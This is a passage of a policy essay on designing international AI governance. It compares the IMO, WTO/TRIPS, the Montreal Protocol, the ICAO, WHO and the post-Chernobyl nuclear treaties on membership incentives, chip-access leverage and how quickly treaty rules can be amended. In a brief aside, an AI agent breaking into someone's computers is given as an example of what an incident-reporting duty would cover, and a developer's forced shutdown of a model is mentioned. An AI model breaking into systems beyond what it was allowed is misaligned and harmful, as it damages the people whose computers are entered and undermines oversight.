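But staying in an organisation does not guarantee cooperation. In October 2025, IMO's members were about to adopt a charge on greenhouse gas emissions from ships. The United States threatened the charge's supporters with port fees and visa restrictions, and the meeting voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. Critics of a universal AI body can cite this vote to argue that a powerful country that dislikes a rule may do more damage as a member than it would from outside.

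### How intellectual property moved to the WTO

A powerful state can also move an issue to a body that suits it better. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN specialized agency since 1974, administered the main treaties on patents and copyright. Those treaties let each country decide whether to grant patents on medicines. India did not grant patents on the drugs themselves, so its companies could copy foreign medicines using different production methods and sell them cheaply. Developing countries, which had a majority in WIPO, tried to loosen the patent treaty further in the early 1980s, but the negotiations collapsed.

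American drug, software and entertainment companies wanted stricter intellectual property rules, with penalties. In 1986 a group of large companies, led by the heads of Pfizer and IBM, persuaded the US government to put the subject on the agenda of the new round of trade talks. India and Brazil objected that it belonged in WIPO. The United States also pressed them outside the talks, and in 1988 it put tariffs on some Brazilian goods because Brazil did not protect drug patents.

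The trade talks had two sources of leverage that WIPO lacked. Rich countries could offer better access to their markets for clothing and farm products in return for stricter patents. Countries also had to accept the final package as a whole, so any country that wanted to join the WTO had to accept its agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS. TRIPS took effect in 1995 and required patents of at least 20 years in nearly every field of technology, including medicines, though poorer countries had extra time to comply. A government that broke the rules could face trade retaliation.

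TRIPS thus combined strict rules with wide membership, but many members accepted rules they did not want. During the AIDS epidemic, campaigners blamed patents for the price of HIV drugs. Poorer countries took the issue to WHO and UN human rights bodies, where they had more support, and then returned to the WTO. In 2001 its members declared that governments could override patents to protect public health. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer called this strategy of moving an issue between institutions "regime shifting" and showed that weaker states can use it too. The United States then changed venue again, writing stricter patent rules into trade deals with individual countries.

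A central AI body may not end forum shopping, though its supporters often argue that it would. WIPO was the central body for intellectual property, and the United States went around it. States dissatisfied with an AI agency could do the same. Washington has already sponsored AI guidance for banks through the Financial Stability Board while rejecting a global structure at the UN, and China has founded WAICO while praising the UN. A central body would need to offer something that members could not easily get elsewhere, as the WTO did with access to markets.

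### How the Montreal Protocol reached every country

The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is the best example of a demanding treaty that everyone joined. It began with the signatures of 24 countries and the European Community, and since 2009 every UN member has belonged to it. Negotiators did not simply rely on goodwill. They changed what each country stood to gain or lose in three ways:

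1. Members stopped trading in the restricted chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and later stopped importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators.
2. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals had ten extra years to comply.
3. From 1991, a fund paid the additional costs that developing countries faced when they replaced the chemicals.

The Montreal Protocol could take effect only when at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled had ratified it. Early members therefore knew that most of the market would be inside, and each new member made it more costly for the others to stay out. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that the treaty's limits on trade with non-members mattered so much because they made joining worthwhile even for governments that cared little about ozone.

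China and India still refused to join without funding. In 1990 other governments agreed to create a fund of $160 million for its first three years, and to add $80 million if those two joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since paid out several billion dollars, which is little compared with the skin cancers and crop losses the treaty has prevented.

The Montreal Protocol had advantages that AI governance lacks. A few companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, came to support controls partly because it expected to sell the substitutes. Scientists could also check compliance without anyone's permission by measuring the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned chemical were rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where the authorities acted and emissions fell. Scientists have no similar way to measure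 from a distance what a developer has trained a model to do.

### Chips and market access

Advanced chips are the closest thing in AI to the chemicals restricted under the Montreal Protocol. American companies design most of them, a Taiwanese company makes most of them, and a Dutch company, ASML, is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could agree to sell chips only to states that accept common safety rules. Taiwan is not a UN member, so it would need a way to take part without signing. The Montreal Protocol had a similar arrangement, which let members trade with an outsider that showed it was following the rules.

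The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022 to stay ahead. Because China cannot end the restrictions by accepting safety rules, they give it no reason to join an agreement. They also encourage China to make its own chips, which it is doing, and this makes any later offer of American chips less attractive. To copy the Montreal Protocol, Washington would have to promise Beijing better chips in return for inspections. American officials who regard AI as a military contest are unlikely to agree to that.

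Access to chips could work better as an incentive for countries in the middle, such as the Gulf states, India and Brazil, which want large data centres and depend on foreign suppliers. Guaranteed access could persuade them to license and report large training runs. Offers of computing time, training places or money for national testing institutes could also help. China's 5,000 training places are a modest example, though they win goodwill rather than compliance with safety rules.

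Neither method puts much pressure on the United States, which controls most of the chips and does not need the money. Access to foreign markets might put more pressure on it, because American developers earn a large part of their income abroad and the EU already attaches conditions to the sale of general-purpose models. If the signatories of the Call adopted the same conditions, a company would find it cheaper to meet them everywhere than to keep a separate version for each market. It might then ask Washington to join, so that its American rivals bore the same costs. DuPont had a similar reason to prefer an international agreement to controls in the United States alone.

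But banning AI models from a market would hurt the countries imposing the ban more than the Montreal Protocol's trade ban on chemicals did. Importers could buy refrigerators from another member of the protocol, whereas a hospital or bank in Oslo that lost the leading American models would have to use worse ones. The United States has also shown at the International Maritime Organization that it will threaten countries whose rules it dislikes. The conditions would therefore have to be light enough for developers to accept without resistance, such as reporting incidents and letting outsiders test a model before release. A treaty with these conditions would be less demanding than one that gave inspectors the right to enter data centres.

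An AI treaty could also copy the Montreal Protocol's threshold and take effect only once its members had two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. That would protect early members from bearing the costs alone. But the treaty could not take effect until the United States joined, because it has well over half of that computing power.

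## Whether international rules can change fast enough

Even a treaty that both the United States and China had joined would go out of date, because it would have to define which models it covers and which tests they must pass, while developers kept changing the models and how they trained them. International organisations change their rules in four main ways, which differ most in what happens when a government does nothing.

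### Four ways to change a rule

When a change needs ratification, a government that does nothing in effect refuses it. Under what is now Article 71 of the IMO's founding convention, an amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the Assembly and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members. It binds every member twelve months later. In November 1991 the Assembly voted to write an existing committee on port paperwork into the convention. That modest change took effect in December 2008, according to i-law's *Amendments to the IMO Convention*. In December 2021 the Assembly voted to enlarge the governing council, which needs about 118 acceptances. The UN Treaty Collection's *Amendments to the Convention on the International Maritime Organization* lists 35, the latest from December 2025.

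Under tacit acceptance, an amendment takes effect unless enough governments object. IMO uses this method for the technical parts of SOLAS, the ship safety treaty, under Article VIII. Once a committee has adopted an amendment, governments normally have two years to object, though the committee can shorten this to one. The amendment fails if more than a third of them object, or if the objectors account for at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for every member that did not object. According to IMO's *Conventions*, governments wanted the new method because none of the amendments to the previous SOLAS treaty between 1966 and 1973 won enough acceptances to take effect. Amendments now generally take 18 to 24 months. For example, the rules on people rescued at sea were adopted in May 2004 and took effect in July 2006.

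ICAO keeps its technical rules in annexes to the Chicago Convention. Under Article 90, its Council, an elected group of member states, can adopt or change an annex by a two-thirds vote, and the change stands unless a majority of all members disapproves. Article 38 requires a country that cannot or will not comply to notify ICAO of the difference. After flight MH370 disappeared in 2014, the Council adopted a rule in November 2015 requiring airlines to track large aircraft over the oceans at least every 15 minutes. The rule applied from November 2018.

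WHO can make regulations under Article 21 of its constitution. Article 22 makes them binding on every member that does not reject them or enter a reservation by a set date. WHO's members amended the main set, the International Health Regulations, on 1 June 2024. The South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, explains that governments had until 19 July 2025 to object and that the changes took effect two months later.

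The table counts from the start of formal work where there is a clear date, and otherwise from adoption.

| Change | Method | Work began | Adopted | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO committee on port paperwork | Ratification | – | November 1991 | December 2008 | 17 years from adoption |
| Larger IMO Council | Ratification | – | November 1993 | November 2002 | 9 years from adoption |
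| SOLAS rules on ship security | Tacit acceptance | November 2001 | December 2002 | July 2004 | 2 years 7 months |
| SOLAS rules on people rescued at sea | Tacit acceptance | November 2001 | May 2004 | July 2006 | 4 years 7 months |
| ICAO aircraft tracking | Annex | May 2014 | November 2015 | November 2018 | 4 years 6 months |
| New International Health Regulations | Opt-out | May 1995 | May 2005 | June 2007 | 12 years |
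| Amended Health Regulations | Opt-out | January 2022 | June 2024 | September 2025 | 3 years 8 months |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | New treaty | December 2021 | May 2025 | Not yet | 5 years so far |
| Notification of nuclear accidents | New treaty | May 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 | 5 months |
| Assistance after nuclear accidents | New treaty | May 1986 | September 1986 | February 1987 | 9 months |

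A single session of the International Maritime Organization's Assembly ordered work on ship security and on people rescued at sea. Both sets of rules used tacit acceptance, under which amendments take effect unless enough governments object. The security rules, which governments wrote after the attacks of 11 September 2001, were ready two years sooner than the rescue rules, where governments disagreed about who had to take in rescued migrants. Tacit acceptance shortens the wait after rules are adopted, but it does little to help governments agree on them in the first place.

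### Health rules since COVID-19

WHO's members have used both a fast and a slow method since the pandemic. The United States proposed amendments to the International Health Regulations in January 2022, and other governments added more than 300 of their own. The final set of amendments is much shorter. It creates a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee to help countries carry out the regulations.

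The opt-out brought the amendments into force quickly but not everywhere. Eleven countries rejected them, including Brazil, Canada, Germany and the United States, which had started the process. Seven said they needed their parliaments' approval first and could withdraw their rejections later. Members had shortened the time for objections from 18 months to 10 in an earlier amendment, which accounts for part of the uneven coverage. If an AI treaty had an opt-out, the country with the most frontier developers could reject an amendment and stay under the old rules.

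The Pandemic Agreement follows the slower route. The World Health Assembly adopted it on 20 May 2025 under Article 19 of WHO's constitution, so it binds only countries that ratify it. Countries cannot sign or ratify it yet because negotiators left the hardest question to an annex, which governments must finish first (WHO, 2026). The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force.

The annex concerns what countries get in return for sharing dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences. African governments want countries or regions to keep the samples and data, and manufacturers to sign contracts before gaining access. The European Union has proposed a different model. Buder (2026) notes in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* that both models include binding contracts and a laboratory network under WHO, but differ on where the material is kept and when a manufacturer's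 duties begin. Governments missed their May 2026 deadline and extended it by a year. In November they were still aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

Poorer countries would probably want a similar bargain over AI, such as access to advanced models in return for accepting common rules. That could take a long time, judging by the annex, which was slow to negotiate even after a pandemic had killed millions of people and everyone had approved the treaty.

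### The exception after Chernobyl

Governments can agree on new international rules within months of a serious accident. A reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until a Swedish power plant detected the radiation two days later. On 21 May, the IAEA's board called for two treaties, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on helping them afterwards. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July and agreed on both texts by 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's members adopted them on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

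The four months of negotiation followed about seven years of preparation, so the experts had earlier work to draw on. The IAEA had tried and failed to agree on an assistance treaty in the 1960s. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, its members decided that a treaty would take too long and that voluntary guidelines should come first. The agency published these in 1984 and 1985. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) describes how quickly the two conventions then replaced the guidelines.

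The treaties also required little. A government had to warn others of an accident and name a contact who could be reached at any hour, but it did not have to change its reactors. Members could opt out of the procedures for settling disputes. The notification treaty needed only three countries' consent to take effect, and others could apply it provisionally while their parliaments considered it. Both superpowers supported the effort.

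This speed left gaps in the treaty. States must report accidents that release radiation across a border and could matter for another country's safety, but the treaty sets no radiation threshold, so the country where the accident happened makes the first judgement. For accidents with nuclear weapons, Article 3 provides only that states "may notify" others. Some governments complained at the time that the duty to report promptly was too weak. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium that probably came from the southern Urals. Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no country ever reported one.

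Governments agreed within months of the explosion to warn one another of accidents, but the treaties did not cover reactor safety either. Governments adopted a separate convention on that in 1994, and it took effect in 1996, ten years after the explosion.

By December 2026, about as much time had passed since the attack on Hugging Face as between Chernobyl and the two treaties. Governments had produced voluntary declarations and an American-Chinese incident channel that existed mainly on paper. The comparison is a little unfair, because the attack killed nobody. But governments could prepare in the same way now by agreeing on what counts as a serious AI incident, who must report it and to whom. If a worse incident followed, they would have a text ready to turn into a treaty. Unlike the nuclear version, it would have to require companies to tell their own government first.

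### Three months between models

Anthropic released a new leading model in February, May, August and November 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August and two updates before the end of the year. The pace held in 2026, when financial regulators were studying Anthropic's Mythos in April and the company had to shut down Mythos 5 in June. At one release every three months, a developer would release about ten models in the time IMO spent on its ship security rules, and almost fifteen in the time WHO's members took to amend the Health Regulations. METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests the gap is growing.

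Most new models do not require a new rule, so counting releases exaggerates the problem. A duty to report that an agent has broken into somebody's computers applies to any model. Governments have not amended the nuclear notification treaty in 40 years, and it has not become less effective.

Rules that contain a number become outdated much faster. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If cheaper chips and better training methods each account for about a threefold fall, a threshold of 10^25 operations would have to drop to roughly 3 × 10^24 after two years to cover equally capable models. IMO's amendments take up to two years to become binding after adoption, so a threshold that followed the same procedure could be about three times too high by the time it took effect.

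AI developers could also slow down. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called on developers to "pace the frontier" until safety work and independent oversight catch up, and that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis support the idea without offering details. This would help, but even at half the present pace, a developer would release five models in the time IMO took to write its security rules.

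### Whether sectoral agencies are any quicker

Sectoral agencies have one advantage in speed, because their treaties already exist. Article 21 of WHO's constitution, for example, lets it make regulations on diagnostic procedures, which might cover AI that diagnoses disease. But in nearly 80 years WHO has used the article for only two subjects, the spread of disease and the naming of diseases.

ICAO can change a binding rule within weeks once governments agree, but reaching agreement can take years. On 22 February 2016 its Council banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft, with effect from 1 April. The change took only 39 days because the ban went into technical instructions that an annex already made binding. Governments had taken more than five years to reach the decision after a cargo plane carrying such batteries caught fire and crashed in Dubai in 2010.

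Agencies also deliberately limit how often their rules change. Shipowners and shipyards dislike constant changes, so SOLAS amendments normally take effect only once every four years. *Future IMO and ILO Legislation* (2025) gives the next date as 1 January 2028. Amendments need at least 18 months between adoption and taking effect, so most new proposals will now wait until 2032, when the binding code for autonomous ships is also due. IMO makes exceptions, as it did for the duty to report lost containers, described in its *Raft of shipping rules in force from 1 January 2026*. Although a four-year cycle suits ships, it would be too slow to be useful for frontier models.

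A body also does not need to be a sectoral agency to use a fast procedure. In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. The Chemical Weapons Convention did not include this family of poisons in its lists of controlled chemicals. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding some of them that October, and the change took effect 20 months later, in June 2020. IMO's security rules took longer. The organisation that oversees the convention deals with one subject and has its own inspectors. The speed of the change depended more on the amendment clause than on whether the organisation was central or sectoral.

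### Locking in a bad design

Cihon and colleagues rank a badly designed central body below fragmentation because it may be so hard to change. They give the example of the ILO, which struggled to reform its procedures in the 1990s. Its constitution reserves ten seats on the governing body for countries "of chief industrial importance". In 1986 members adopted an amendment to abolish these seats, but it had still not taken effect in 2019. Negotiators also copy earlier designs into new treaties. They took the Kyoto Protocol's targets and timetables from the Montreal Protocol, where the idea had come from a treaty on air pollution.

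Two nuclear treaties show how giving a fixed group of countries a special role can cause lasting problems. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers only the five countries that tested a weapon before 1967, and any amendment needs the consent of all five. India first tested a device in 1974, so it cannot join as a nuclear power unless the treaty is amended. The 1996 nuclear test ban cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and thirty years later some still have not. An AI treaty that named today's leading AI countries, or gave them permanent seats, would risk the same problems. The IAEA has a better rule, under which its board designates the countries most advanced in nuclear technology as members each year, so a newcomer can gain a seat without an amendment.

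The warning is persuasive for a strong body with exclusive authority, because nobody could work around its mistakes, but less so for a weaker one. Donors dissatisfied with the UN's work on AIDS set up the Global Fund outside it, and rich countries moved intellectual property from WIPO to the WTO. Fragmentation also makes rules hard to change, since each existing agency has a founding treaty that may be as hard to amend as the IMO's. Waiting for the perfect design has drawbacks too. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told the negotiators of the pandemic annex, "You do not need to design a perfect system for all time", and asked for one that members could strengthen as they learned.

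### Keeping a treaty up to date

A review date helps if members can act on the result. Under the Montreal Protocol, experts must assess the controls at least every four years. Members can then tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote. The change binds everyone, including those who voted against it, six months after formal notice. In June 1990 members replaced a planned 50% cut in the main ozone-depleting chemicals with a complete phase-out by 2000, and the decision took legal effect the following March. In 1992 they brought the date for richer countries forward to 1996. A similar clause could let the members of an AI treaty adjust a computing threshold every year. Reviews without such a power achieve much less. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's members meet every five years to review it, but in 2015 and 2022 they could not agree on a final document. The coming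 review of the UN's AI panel and dialogue could also end without agreement.

Expiry clauses are riskier. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it. Countries without nuclear weapons used the occasion to obtain stronger reviews and a promise to conclude the test ban, but they lost that leverage when the members made the treaty permanent. A treaty with an expiry date can also lapse. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. This ended its legal limits and each side's right to inspect the other, although inspections had stopped in 2020. An expiry date makes sense for an experimental AI forum that might outlive its usefulness. For an inspectorate, it would let any large member close the organisation by refusing to renew it.

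The most useful way to keep international AI rules current is to leave technical standards out of the treaty. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety does this. Its preamble, which *Nuclear Safety* (2019) reproduces, commits members to "fundamental safety principles" and leaves the details to guidelines that experts keep up to date. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Switzerland proposed amending the convention to add a stricter rule on reactor design. Governments rejected the amendment in February 2015 and issued a non-binding declaration instead. The next month, the IAEA's board approved revised safety requirements, which did not need ratification.

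Those requirements do not automatically bind the convention's members, so the convention gained speed but lost legal force. The EU's AI Act avoids part of that trade-off. The Commission can change the threshold of 10^25 operations on its own, and the new figure becomes law unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. Governments accept this partly because the EU has its own parliament and courts. An AI treaty would have neither, so its members would probably want a right to opt out of each new threshold. They could limit the damage by requiring countries that opt out to explain publicly which models they are exempting and why.
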